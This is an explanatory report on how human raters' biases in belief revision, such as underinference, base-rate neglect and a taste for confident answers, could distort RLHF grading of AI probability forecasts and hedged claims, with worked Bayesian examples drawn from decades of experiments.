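# How biases in belief revision affect human grading of AI forecasts and hedged claims

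## How people grade AI forecasts, and what belief revision means

Companies that build AI models pay people to compare the models' answers, and they train later versions on the comparisons. Many of the answers express uncertainty with a probability ("70% likely") or a hedge, which is a word or phrase such as "perhaps" or "I am not sure". To grade such an answer, a person has to weigh the evidence too, because judging whether 70% is sensible requires some idea of what the figure should be. Psychologists and economists use the terms belief revision and belief updating for changing an opinion in response to new evidence. In sixty years of experiments, they have found that people make systematic errors when they do this, and those errors can affect the grades.

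Suppose a user asks whether the central bank will cut its interest rate at next month's meeting. One AI answer gives a 90% chance of a cut and the other gives 60%. Both cite the same weak jobs report. A rater (someone a company pays or asks to grade AI outputs) must pick the better answer four weeks before the bank decides.

Written grading standards often require knowledge that this rater lacks. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for grading honesty from 1 to 5. A confident answer that is entirely wrong gets a 1, and "I don't know" gets a 3. Stated confidence above 80 counts as high, and 60 counts as moderate. The scale makes sense when the answer is known, but before the meeting it isn't, so the rater has to use a personal estimate instead.

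### From a choice to a trained model

The usual method for turning such choices into training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes it in three steps, with summaries of Reddit posts as the material:

1. People compare outputs. The researchers sampled several summaries of each post and asked evaluators to select the best. The records of such choices are preference data.
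2. The researchers train a reward model on the choices. It takes a post and a summary and predicts the log odds that the evaluators would judge this summary the better one.
3. They treat that prediction as a reward and train the language model, by reinforcement learning, to produce summaries that earn more of it.

Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts the count one stage earlier, with training the model to follow instructions. He also notes that RLHF is now only one part of what developers do after a model's initial training. Another part is reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which suits mathematics and code because a program can check the answer. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says that developers use preferences when there is no right answer. Forecasts fall between these two cases because they have a right answer, but nobody can check it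 until later.

The link between choices and scores in step 2 is normally the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Give each answer a score r. The model then assumes that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Only the difference between scores matters, and two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If 70 raters in 100 choose the 90% forecast over the 60% one, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it reduces −log of the chance above, with the chosen answer as A. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation".

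Preference data leaves out much of the rater's judgment. In early RLHF work at Anthropic, raters marked how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, but the marks were reduced to a plain choice for training, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*. He adds that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. The data also doesn't record why a rater chose an answer, so the entry is the same whether the rater picks the 90% forecast after careful thought about interest rates, gives the jobs report too much weight, or simply likes firm answers.

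### What would make one forecast better

Forecasters have two standard ways to judge probabilities, and both need outcomes. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 90% chance, about nine in ten of them occur. Calibration is measured over a long record, so one rate decision cannot show that a 90% forecast was badly calibrated. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because a forecaster who gives every meeting the long-run frequency of cuts would be well calibrated but could not tell anyone whether a cut next month is more or less likely than usual.

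The Brier score measures accuracy on each question as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the bank cuts, the 90% forecast scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and the 60% forecast scores 0.16. If it does not cut, they score 0.81 and 0.36. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives average scores from October 2025 of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

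The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. If the real chance of the event is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is the same for every forecast, so the forecast nearer to q does better on average. The halfway point between 60% and 90% is 75%, so a rater who wants to reward expected accuracy should choose the bolder answer if the chance of a cut is above 75% and the more cautious one if it is below. The rater's choice therefore depends on their own probability of a cut, and on how they arrived at it.

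### Bayes' rule and Grether's two exponents

Bayes' rule gives the standard for getting there. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. The rule is simplest in odds (a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1), the form that Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, uses in his review of the experiments:

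posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a rater thought a cut was as likely as not, which is odds of 1 to 1, and weak jobs reports like this one come four times as often before a cut as before a decision to hold. The posterior odds are then 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, and the 90% forecast is the better choice.

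Real people depart from the rule, and the economist David Grether found a compact way to describe how. Grether (1980), in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*, tested the psychologists' claim that people ignore prior information when they revise beliefs. The generalisation behind his analysis puts an exponent on each part:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

When c and d both equal 1, this is Bayes' rule. If c is below 1, the person treats the evidence as weaker than it is, which Benjamin calls underinference. Overinference is the opposite error, with c above 1. If d is below 1, the person gives the prior too little weight, which is called base-rate neglect. A d above 1 is so rare in experiments that it has no accepted name. Taking logarithms turns the rule into a sum, c times the log likelihood ratio plus d times the log prior odds, so researchers can estimate both exponents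 by ordinary regression. The absolute value of the log likelihood ratio is the signal strength, which measures how far the evidence should move a belief.

The table below applies the rule to the interest-rate question. The jobs report has a likelihood ratio of 4 in every row, and the last column gives the answer that a rater with that row's posterior should choose.

| Prior | c | d | Posterior | Answer chosen |
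|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 80% | 90% forecast |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 67% | 60% forecast |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1 | 89% | 90% forecast |
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 50% | 60% forecast |
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 80% | 90% forecast |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 60% forecast |

Underinference alone reverses the choice in the second row. Overinference in the third row makes the posterior wrong but leaves the choice right, so a comparison can hide an error. In the fifth row, the rater reads the jobs report correctly but forgets that cuts are uncommon, and arrives at 80% when Bayes' rule gives 50%. This is over-reaction, a belief that moves further than it should, without overinference. A person can even read evidence too weakly and still over-react if they neglect the prior enough.

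The two faults cancel in the last row only because the prior and the evidence are equally strong and point in opposite directions. If the prior had been 80%, Bayes' rule would give 94%, and the same rater would have stayed at 80%. Benjamin points out that the sizes of c and d matter, not just their ratio, so findings of underinference and base-rate neglect do not contradict each other. In his reading of the literature, people usually show both. He uses the exponents only to describe behaviour, and expects them to vary with the kind of problem.

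Grether's results suggest some caution about applying a laboratory figure to raters. He confirmed that subjects neglected priors when they were inexperienced or had no money at stake, but found the evidence less clear for the rest. Raters do not obviously belong in either group, because they may have graded thousands of answers, but a flat fee per comparison gives them no financial stake in whether the bank cuts.

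### Where the rater's own revision comes in

So far the rater has revised one belief, about the event. Errors in this belief affect grading most directly, because a wrong posterior about the rate cut leads to a wrong choice between the two answers. The rater may also be revising a belief about the model, or checking a revision to the model's forecasts, and Bayes' rule applies to each separately.

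A rater who has seen a model's earlier forecasts can check whether events it gave a 90% chance happened about 90% of the time. For example, the model might be calibrated, or it might be overconfident, with its 90% forecasts coming true only 70% of the time. A hit is about 1.3 times (0.9/0.7) as likely from the calibrated model, and a miss is three times as likely from the overconfident one. It therefore takes between four and five hits to offset one miss, and nine hits and one miss favour the calibrated model by only about 3 to 1. A rater who drops a model after a single bad miss, or trusts it fully after nine hits, has weighed the record wrongly. In many comparisons, the rater sees no record and has only the wording of the answer to go on.

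The other case arises when a forecast changes. Say the model gave 60% last week and gives 90% after the jobs report. Its odds went from 1.5 to 9, a factor of 6, and the rater has to judge whether the report justified that change. If it did, a rater with c at 0.5 would still treat the report as a factor of about 2.4 and think the forecast should have stopped near 79%. The rater would therefore see a correct Bayesian update as an overreaction. This error concerns the size of the revision, so it can occur even if the rater has no prior opinion about interest rates and simply accepts last week's 60%.

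Professionals publicly judge forecasts by how much they move. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment praises its superforecasters for having "barely budged" when there was no signal from the US Federal Reserve, and faults AI forecasts tied to market trackers for moving whenever the market moves. The superforecasters were right, but one outcome is weak evidence of whether the market's movement carried information. Good Judgment also sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

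### Why the rater's errors matter more than they did

Raters who disagreed with an AI forecast had good reason to mark it down when AI forecasts were plainly worse than those of informed people, but that reason has weakened. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters from the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026, when the 95% confidence interval ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. Metaculus warned at the time that a difference too small to detect is not the same as a tie. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals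 by 12.08 points, so the finding applies only to the best systems.

Disputed evidence from another benchmark, ForecastBench, supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* states its finding in its title. Good Judgment replies that language models have not equalled its superforecasters in its client work, which is admittedly a small sample. It also cites the large leads of the Metaculus professionals, but those leads mostly disappeared in the two 2026 seasons. *The copier line* raises a different concern. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than the market price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. So on questions that come with a market price, parity may partly reflect people and machines relying on the same number.

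Most raters are not superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* puts the median member of the public 22nd on the Institute's leaderboard in October 2025, by which time language models already forecast better than the average person. Suppose a rater calls yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and that the rater's mistakes and the model's are independent. If the model is right 55% of the time, the rater is right in about 66% of their disagreements. If the model is right 80% of the time, the same rater is right in only about 37% of them. A rater who grades by their own opinion will then penalise the better forecast in most disagreements.

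### Four views of the error

Researchers who agree on this arithmetic can still expect different mistakes from raters. Some cite the many experiments in which c is below 1 and think raters revise too little. They predict that raters will mark down forecasts that moved a long way for good reason. Others think raters revise too much, chiefly because the latest news makes them neglect the base rate. A third group thinks people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. A fourth attributes much of the trouble to something other than belief revision: raters like confident answers, and if they grade after the event, they reward whoever turned out right, even by luck. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalise admissions of uncertainty and often choose a confident, slightly wrong response over a hedged, accurate one. It presents this as an argument about how RLHF works and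 reports no new measurements of raters.

These biases differ most visibly in the direction of the error they predict, as the rate question shows. With even prior odds and a strong jobs report, a rater who revises too little picks the 60% forecast when the 90% one is better. With a low base rate, a rater who neglects it picks the 90% forecast when the 60% one is better. A rater who prefers confident forecasts picks 90% in both situations, and would do so even if the answers didn't mention the jobs report.

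Preference data records only the rater's choice, so it is harder to tell whether a poor choice comes from a mistaken belief or from taste. An experimenter could separate the two by asking for the rater's own probability first. If a rater writes down 65% and then chooses the 90% forecast, a mistake in applying Bayes' rule does not explain the choice. No one appears to have measured how far raters depart from the rule while producing preference data, so the evidence for each explanation currently comes from experiments with other people doing related tasks.

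Some of the error in how people grade hedges carries over into reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) assumes that an unbiased reward model should rank direct correct answers first, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers. Every reward model in the study scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged. This fits the view that raters reward confidence, but it would also fit raters who sincerely and mistakenly take a hedge as a sign that the answer is probably wrong.

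The views also differ on where to correct the error. If raters misread evidence, a developer can train them or show them the base rate before they choose. Pooling ratings from many people helps if their mistakes differ, but does little if they all err in the same direction. If raters simply prefer confident answers, no amount of teaching about probability may change that, and it would be better to correct the reward model. A developer who is willing to wait for the bank's decision can score the forecasts against it without using raters.

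## The view that raters revise too little

Much of the evidence that people under-react comes from a puzzle about poker chips. One bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. What is the chance that this is the mostly red bag? Benjamin reports that most people's intuitive answer is roughly 70% or 80%, but the correct answer is 97%. He takes the example from Ward Edwards, the psychologist who began this line of research.

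A red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag, and a blue chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the other, so each blue chip cancels a red one. That leaves four red chips and a likelihood ratio of (7/3)^4, or about 30. Because the prior odds were even, the posterior odds are also about 30 to 1, a probability of about 97%. A person who answers 70% has odds of 7 to 3, which would be right after a single red chip. In Grether's notation, c is 0.25 for that person and about 0.41 for someone who answers 80%. If raters weigh evidence this way, a forecast of 97% will look reckless to them even when that is the correct probability.

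### Edwards's experiments

Edwards and his colleagues at the University of Michigan ran real versions of the puzzle under contract to the US Air Force. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) describes one with five undergraduates. Each saw 24 sequences of 20 chips and gave a probability for each type of bag after every chip, without learning which type was correct. Four of the five answered as if the 70–30 bags were between 50–50 and 56–44. When the correct probability was above 99.9%, the students gave figures between 80% and 90%.

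The response scale might have caused this, since probabilities stop at 100% and a person who reaches 90% early has little room left. Odds have no upper limit, so the Michigan group compared the two by dividing 15 students among three ways of answering. Some spread 100 washers over two pegs to show a probability, some stated odds aloud, and some set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds. Using odds helped, but c was still far below 1. It averaged about 0.22 with the washers, 0.31 with spoken odds and 0.35 with the pointer.

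Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, varied the priors, the number of chips, how informative each chip was, the payoffs and the way subjects answered. Subjects were usually conservative, the Michigan group's term for revising too little. Changing the priors did not affect conservatism, but subjects were less conservative when each chip was less informative. With payoffs, subjects learned more and differed less from one another.

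Phillips, Hays and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in complex probabilistic inference*, tried a harder task, replacing the chips with dots on a simulated radar display. A dot could fall in any of twelve sectors, and subjects had to judge which of four states was producing the dots. They could see all the probabilities they needed. In an experiment of the same design in Edwards's 1965 report, no subject came close to being as certain as the data justified.

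In *Conservatism in human information processing*, a reprint of a 1968 chapter, Edwards (2013) gives the rule of thumb that it takes "anywhere from two to five observations to do one observation's worth of ...". The people who answer 70% in the standard example need four observations.

### How large the shortfall is

Benjamin collected 16 papers with experiments of this type, in which people saw a whole sample at once and then gave a posterior. He used problems with equal priors so that base-rate neglect would not affect the estimate of c. The average c was 0.20, with a standard error of 0.063. In experiments that paid participants for accuracy, it was 0.38. Using these two values as exponents in the standard example gives 66% and 78%, close to what people say.

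The estimates are less extreme when people see less evidence at a time. For a single chip, c averaged 0.70, or 0.86 when participants were paid. Eight other papers estimated c in experiments where evidence arrived piece by piece. Their estimates ranged from 0.25 to 1.23, with a weighted average of 0.53. In several such studies, between a third and a half of participants did not change their answer after a new piece of evidence. Benjamin concludes that underinference is "by far the dominant direction of bias", and says the strength of the evidence for this surprised him.

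None of these figures describes raters in general. If the experiments are a guide, a rater who considers one clear piece of news may revise fairly close to the amount Bayes' rule implies, but a rater who considers a large body of evidence at once may revise by only a fraction of what the evidence warrants.

### Strength and weight

All nine papers that Benjamin found on the effect of sample size show more underinference with larger samples. In one extreme case, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two decks of cards marked *a* or *b*, one with two-thirds *a*s and the other with one-third, and asked how likely it was that a sample came from the first deck. The median answers were 68% after four *a*s and two *b*s, 70% after eight and four, and 70% after 40 and 20. The correct answers are 80%, 94% and 99.9999%. People seemed to respond to the two-to-one proportion and ignore the number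 of cards.

Tversky and Dale Griffin developed this into a general account and published it in 1992. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, describes the main experiment. Sixteen Stanford students imagined a coin that lands on one side three times in five, but weren't told which side. They saw 12 samples of spins and, for each one, estimated the chance that the coin favoured heads, with a $20 prize for the most accurate student. Four of the samples had exactly five more heads than tails, so the correct answer was the same for all four. The last column of the table gives the value of c that the median answer implies.

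| Heads | Tails | Correct answer | Median answer | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 88% | 92.5% | 1.24 |
| 7 | 2 | 88% | 77% | 0.60 |
| 11 | 6 | 88% | 64.5% | 0.29 |
| 19 | 14 | 88% | 60% | 0.20 |

Griffin and Tversky called the lopsidedness of a sample its strength and the number of observations its weight. For these coins, strength is the margin as a share of the sample, and signal strength is that share times the sample size times a constant. Under Bayes' rule, the share and the sample size should therefore count equally, each with a coefficient of 1 on a logarithmic scale. The published estimates were 0.81 for the share and 0.31 for the sample size. Benjamin's larger collection gives 0.85 and 0.41.

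This account supports the case for under-reaction only when evidence is plentiful and somewhat mixed. When the students saw five heads out of five, they revised their beliefs too much. Benjamin regards that result as unusual, since other experiments with samples of three or five do not generally find overinference. He also cites a replication with fuller financial incentives that found underinference at every sample size after controlling for the subjects' attitudes to risk.

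Raters should err most in cases like an AI forecast based on a large poll with a narrow lead. A lead of 52% to 48% looks like weak evidence, so a rater who pays little attention to the sample size will think a confident forecast overstates the evidence.

### Why people stop short

One explanation is that people misjudge how likely each bag is to produce a given sample. The mostly red bag produces exactly eight reds in 12 draws about 23% of the time, and the mostly blue bag does so only 0.8% of the time. Someone who thinks the mostly blue bag would do it 8% of the time can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still arrive at 74%. Benjamin describes two experiments that measured both people's beliefs about samples and the conclusions they drew. The two matched closely, though the experiments had only 24 and 17 subjects. This explanation doesn't easily account for why people also revise too little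 after seeing a single chip, since a person who knows that a bag is 70% red presumably expects a red chip 70% of the time.

Edwards thought people stay too close to the prior mainly because, although they understand what each item of evidence means, they give it too little weight when they combine it with everything else. Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, tested a method in which people judged only the likelihood ratio of each item and a computer combined the ratios. In a task with a known correct answer, this method performed roughly as well as the optimum and far better than people who estimated the posterior odds themselves. Benjamin is more cautious about earlier experiments in which people supplied their own likelihoods and still revised too little, because they may have been unsure of their figures and the calculation of the correct answer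 assumed that the items were independent. He counts underinference from a single chip as evidence for Edwards's explanation, but it fits poorly with the claim that people read each item accurately.

People may also simply avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, as Du Charme (1969) argues in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*. Benjamin reports that in Du Charme's experiments, people's answers nearly matched Bayes' rule when the correct log odds were between −1 and +1, and fell short only beyond that range. This reluctance probably contributes, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the median answers in the coin experiment ranged from 60% to 92.5% even though the correct answer was 88% in all four rows of the table.

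Benjamin finds some evidence for all three causes and wants experiments that would separate them. Knowing the cause would matter for grading. A rater who merely dislikes writing "97%" may still recognise that a 97% forecast is better than a 75% one, because choosing between them doesn't require stating a number. But if raters combine evidence badly, they will choose wrongly, most often when an answer gives many separate reasons.

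### What this predicts for grading

Suppose a user asks whether a merger will close by the end of the year, and the rater starts at 50%. Both AI answers cite the same five independent developments, each twice as likely if the merger will close as if it will not. The likelihood ratio is 2^5, or 32, and the correct posterior is 97%. One answer gives 95% and the other 75%. A rater who raises the likelihood ratio to the power c = 0.38, Benjamin's average for paid subjects, arrives at 79%. This is closer to 75% than to 95%, so the rater chooses the 75% forecast and marks down the better one for moving too far.

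A rater with the wrong posterior can still make the right choice, as in the interest-rate example, so the bias does the most damage when a moderate alternative is close to the probability at which the rater stopped revising. The bias should also affect how raters grade hedges. Someone who has reached only 79% will find "probably" better judged than "almost certainly". The third or half of people who don't revise at all will prefer whichever forecast stayed closest to the prior.

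If c falls as evidence accumulates, the problem also grows as the case for a bold forecast gets stronger. Adding good reasons to an answer would still raise the rater's estimate, but by a shrinking share of the increase that those reasons justify.

### Are the experiments a fair test?

The main objection is that real evidence often repeats itself, while each draw of a chip from a bag in the experiments is independent of the others. Edwards raised this possibility in his 1965 report. If you see John in the office, then look again and see John, you don't conclude that two people are there. People who are used to repetition may discount the eighth red chip out of habit, and outside the laboratory that habit would often serve them well. Benjamin notes that Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy made a similar argument in 1973 and held that people update correctly in the settings they are used to.

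The objection also applies to AI answers, which may cite five articles that all derive from one press release. If the five developments in the merger example are one development reported five times, the likelihood ratio is 2, the correct posterior is 67%, and the 75% forecast is the better choice. In that case, a rater would have been right to discount the list.

The experiments also included very little weak evidence. A red chip from a 70–30 bag has a likelihood ratio of 2.3, and much of what raters read in the news is probably less informative. Edwards himself found that people sometimes revise too much when evidence is weak. In a simulated war game, 20 students received messages that were almost equally likely under every hypothesis (19% to 22%), and only students who had worked with stronger evidence first revised their beliefs too much. Benjamin also reports overinference when the two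 bags are nearly alike, and later experiments focused on weak signals found the same.

Defenders can reply that artificiality alone does not explain the results. Payment reduces underinference but leaves most of it in place. Conservatism appeared again in a study of 64 people in Edwards's 1966 report, under realistically complicated, military-style conditions. Benjamin adds that everyone has enough experience of coins to know how they behave, and that critics have not established what real-world evidence is typically like. Professionals can show the same tendency, as when radiologists give AI advice too little weight. But one experiment Benjamin cites found that accounting students underinferred less when the problem was about accounting, so familiarity with a subject may also help raters. Benjamin lists base-rate neglect, but not underinference, among the biases that are relatively well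 documented outside the laboratory.

The reply is least convincing for weak evidence, where the defenders' own data contain exceptions. It is much more convincing for forecasts that rest on a lot of independent evidence. Those forecasts should be confident, so a rater who revises too little would do the most harm when grading them.

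## The view that raters revise too much

The view that people revise their beliefs too much began as an objection to conservatism, the view that they revise too little. In the late 1960s Tversky, who had trained under Edwards, lectured on conservatism to Kahneman's graduate class at the Hebrew University. Kahneman was sceptical, because in everyday life he saw people jump to conclusions from very little data. Benjamin recounts that Kahneman's reaction made Tversky doubt the idea, and the two went on to document many cases in which people revise too much. If raters do this, they will mark down forecasts that stay sensibly close to the base rate, which is how often the event happens in similar cases.

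### Judging by resemblance

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people often judge probability by resemblance, which they called the representativeness heuristic. For example, people asked how likely a man is to be an engineer instead judge how much he sounds like one. They leave out the number of engineers in the group he comes from, because it has no bearing on how much he sounds like an engineer.

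Their 1973 test used a description of Jack, a careful, conservative man who likes carpentry and mathematical puzzles. One group of participants was told that the description came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and another group was told 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. However strongly the description points to engineering, the first group's odds that Jack was an engineer should have been about 5.4 times the second group's. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, give the average answers for Jack and four similar men as 55% and 50%. Those odds differ by a factor of 1.2, which corresponds to a d of about 0.12.

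The participants had understood the base rates, since they answered with the share of engineers in the pool when they got no description. But when they read about Dick, whose description gave no clue to his job, the median answer in both groups was 50%. The result for Dick has not replicated reliably, and Benjamin lists several experiments in which people stuck to the base rate. Researchers have replicated the result for Jack many times, though people usually give the base rate some weight.

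Neglect also appears when all the information is statistical. In the best-known problem, a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. Only 15% of the city's cabs are green, and the witness identifies colours correctly 80% of the time. The probability that the cab was green is 41%. When Maya Bar-Hillel posed the problem, 36% of respondents said 80% and only about 10% came close to 41%. She concluded that people drop a base rate when it seems irrelevant to the case in front of them. Neglect was far less common when the problem said that 85% of cab *accidents* involved blue cabs, which suggests why the base rate applies. Raters might take a base rate more seriously if the AI answer explains why it is relevant.

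These were hypothetical questions, but Grether drew real balls and paid some of his subjects for accuracy. In one urn two-thirds of the balls were of one type, and in the other urn half were. Subjects knew the prior, saw six balls and guessed the urn. If four of the six balls are of that type, the sample matches the first urn's proportions exactly, but the likelihood ratio is only 1.4. With a prior of one-third, the first urn's posterior is 41%, so the second urn is the better guess. Grether's subjects tended to favour an urn when the sample matched its proportions exactly. His later experiments gave much less clear results, and Benjamin found almost no effect of an exact match in his pooled data.

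The neglect is better established than this explanation for it. In Benjamin's pooled data, the average d is 0.60, with a standard error of 0.066. In the experiments that paid participants for accuracy, it is 0.43. Those experiments used different problems, so the lower figure isn't proof that payment makes people worse, but there is no sign that payment corrects the bias.

### What neglect does to a grade

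Suppose a user asks whether a bill will become law this year. One in ten similar bills does. This one has just won a committee vote, and such wins are four times as common among bills that pass as among bills that fail. The prior odds are 1 to 9, so Bayes' rule gives 4 to 9, or 31%. A rater with c = 1 and d = 0.5 takes the square root of the prior odds, which is 1 to 3, then multiplies by 4 to get 4 to 3, or 57%. If one AI answer gives 31% and another gives 60%, this rater picks 60%, because the correct 31% looks too low, as though it left out the vote. The rater would mark down a hedge such as "still unlikely, though the vote helps" for the same reason.

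The size of the error depends on which estimate of d applies. With a d of 0.60 the rater reaches 52%, and with 0.43 about 61%. But in experiments where evidence arrived piece by piece, Benjamin and colleagues report an average d of 0.88 alongside the average c of 0.53 mentioned earlier. A rater with those values would reach only 23%, below the correct answer, because underinference lowers the estimate more than base-rate neglect raises it.

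Neglect can also be the stronger of the two. Griffin and Tversky ran a second study with the same kind of biased coin but varied the prior probability that it favoured heads. Participants knew the prior and saw the result of ten spins. The table gives some of the median answers that Benjamin and colleagues reproduce.

| Prior that the coin favours heads | Heads in ten spins | Correct answer | Median answer |
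|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 84% | 70% |
| 10% | 7 | 36% | 60% |
| 90% | 7 | 98% | 85% |
| 90% | 6 | 95% | 70% |
| 90% | 5 | 90% | 60% |

People underestimated how strong seven heads were as evidence when the prior was even. Yet when the prior was 10%, they revised their estimates far past the correct answer after seeing the same seven heads.

This happens when evidence contradicts a strong prior, and most textbook examples have that form. Benjamin and colleagues point out that new evidence usually agrees with the prior. If a disease affects 5% of people and a test is right 90% of the time, someone who ignores the base rate completely will put the chance of disease at 90% after a positive result, when the correct figure is 32%. But 86% of results are negative, and after a negative result the same person will put the chance at 10%, when it is actually below 1%. This person's beliefs move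 too much but are, on average, less certain than they should be.

Confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes, counteracts base-rate neglect. Benjamin guesses that confirmation bias has the larger effect when the prior is near 50% and that base-rate neglect does when the prior is extreme, but he knows of no experiment that has tested this.

### Supporting evidence that lowers a belief

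Strong neglect of the prior can make a rater lower an estimate after seeing supporting evidence, which Benjamin calls the moderation effect. Suppose a rater gives a senator a 90% chance of re-election and then reads a mildly favourable poll with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Bayes' rule raises the probability to about 92%. A rater with d = 0.5 first shrinks the prior odds from 9 to 3, then multiplies by 1.2 and ends at 3.6 to 1, or 78%, which is 12 points lower than before the poll. At this prior, any supporting evidence with a likelihood ratio below 3 lowers the rater's estimate. If offered forecasts of 92% and 80%, the rater would choose 80% and regard the 92% forecast as overconfident, even though it is better.

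The last three rows of the table show the effect in real answers. People started from 90%, saw favourable or neutral evidence, and finished lower. A dislike of extreme numbers cannot fully explain this, just as it cannot fully explain underinference. In three problems from the study, the correct answer was 95% or 96%. The median answer was 90% when the prior was 50%, 83% when it was 67%, and 70% when it was 90%, so people were willing to say 90% when the evidence came from the coin rather than the prior.

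One of Bar-Hillel's problems provides weaker support. The base rate was 80%, the evidence was favourable and the correct answer was 97%, but the most common answer was 75%. Three of the four beads in the sample were blue, so people may simply have reported that proportion.

Neglect also makes the order of evidence matter if people revise after every item, because each revision shrinks the weight of everything before it. In the merger example, a rater with c = 1 and d = 0.5 who revises after each of the five developments reaches 79% instead of 97%, the same figure as the rater who read the whole list too weakly. If one of the five developments is instead equally strong evidence against the merger, the correct answer is 89% in any order, but this rater ends at 78% when that development comes first and 49% when it comes last. Benjamin considers it plausible that people revise item by item, though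 he calls the evidence thin.

### Predicting an outcome or judging its cause

The question people answer can also change how far they revise. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave 279 people online two tasks about firms that were either good or bad. A good firm's share price grew by 100 units a month on average and a bad firm's by 0, with large random swings. In one task, participants saw one month's growth and gave the probability that the firm was good. In the other, they saw the same information and predicted the next month's growth. The two answers should be the same number, because a 57% chance that the firm is good implies expected growth of 57 units. The instructions explained this calculation.

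| | Probability that the firm is good | Forecast of next month's growth |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that under-reacted | 60.8% | 39.7% |
| Answers that over-reacted | 24.1% | 53.9% |
| Average revision | 14.3 | 32.7 |
| Correct average revision | 23.3 | 23.3 |

The same people revised too little when they judged the firm and too much when they predicted its growth. In a fifth of the forecasts, they answered 100 after good news or 0 after bad news, as if they were certain after one month what kind of firm it was. In another 12%, they repeated the growth figure they had just seen. Both shortcuts were rare when they judged the firm. Difficulty with the arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause. Another 100 people made their forecasts with their own probability still on the screen, and they revised the probability by 10.1 on average and the forecast by 29.8.

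Fan and colleagues think people rely on whichever number looks most like the one they have to give. Past growth looks like future growth but not like a probability, and the gap disappeared when 60 other people had to give the probability that the firm's revenue would rise, which it always did for good firms and never for bad ones. People also revised more when they predicted a future month (44.9 on average) than when they estimated a past month they had not seen (27.9).

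The wording of a grading question could therefore matter. A rater might want a small revision when asked "Does this report show that the economy is weakening?", which is about a cause, and a large one when asked "Is this a good forecast of next quarter's growth?", which is about an outcome. However, nobody in the study graded anyone else's answer, and the over-reaction was clearest for forecasts of a quantity. When prices could only go up or down and people gave probabilities, forecasts moved more than judgments about the firm (14.2 against 11.0, after rescaling) but still less than the correct 18.7. So for yes-or-no questions, the experiment is better evidence of a difference between the two wordings than of over-reaction.

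### Details that carry no evidence

AI forecasts often come with a long rationale, and much of it may be background that has no bearing on the probability. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to such material in a story about thefts in a small town. They split 379 participants at a laboratory in Siena between this story and two comparison conditions. Those who read the story saw ten clues and reported after each one how likely each of the two suspects was to be guilty. An incriminating clue was 1.5 times as likely to name the thief as the innocent suspect. Other clues named neither suspect, and the instructions made clear that these were equally likely whoever was guilty, so participants should not have changed their estimates in response to them.

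Participants changed their answers after 76% of the irrelevant clues, and their answers were off by 14 percentage points on average. In one comparison condition, people saw a message that there was no new clue instead of an irrelevant clue. They still changed their answers 62% of the time, but their average error was only 5 points. In an abstract version with coloured balls, the figures were 64% and 10 points.

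The irrelevant clues pulled beliefs back towards 50% for each suspect, as if people had discarded some of what they had learned. About 45% of those who read the story were best described by a rule of using the real clues and then returning to 50% after an irrelevant one, compared with 11% of those who saw the "no new clue" message. Base-rate neglect predicts only a partial return to 50%. With d = 0.5, a person who had reached 90% would fall to 75% after an irrelevant clue.

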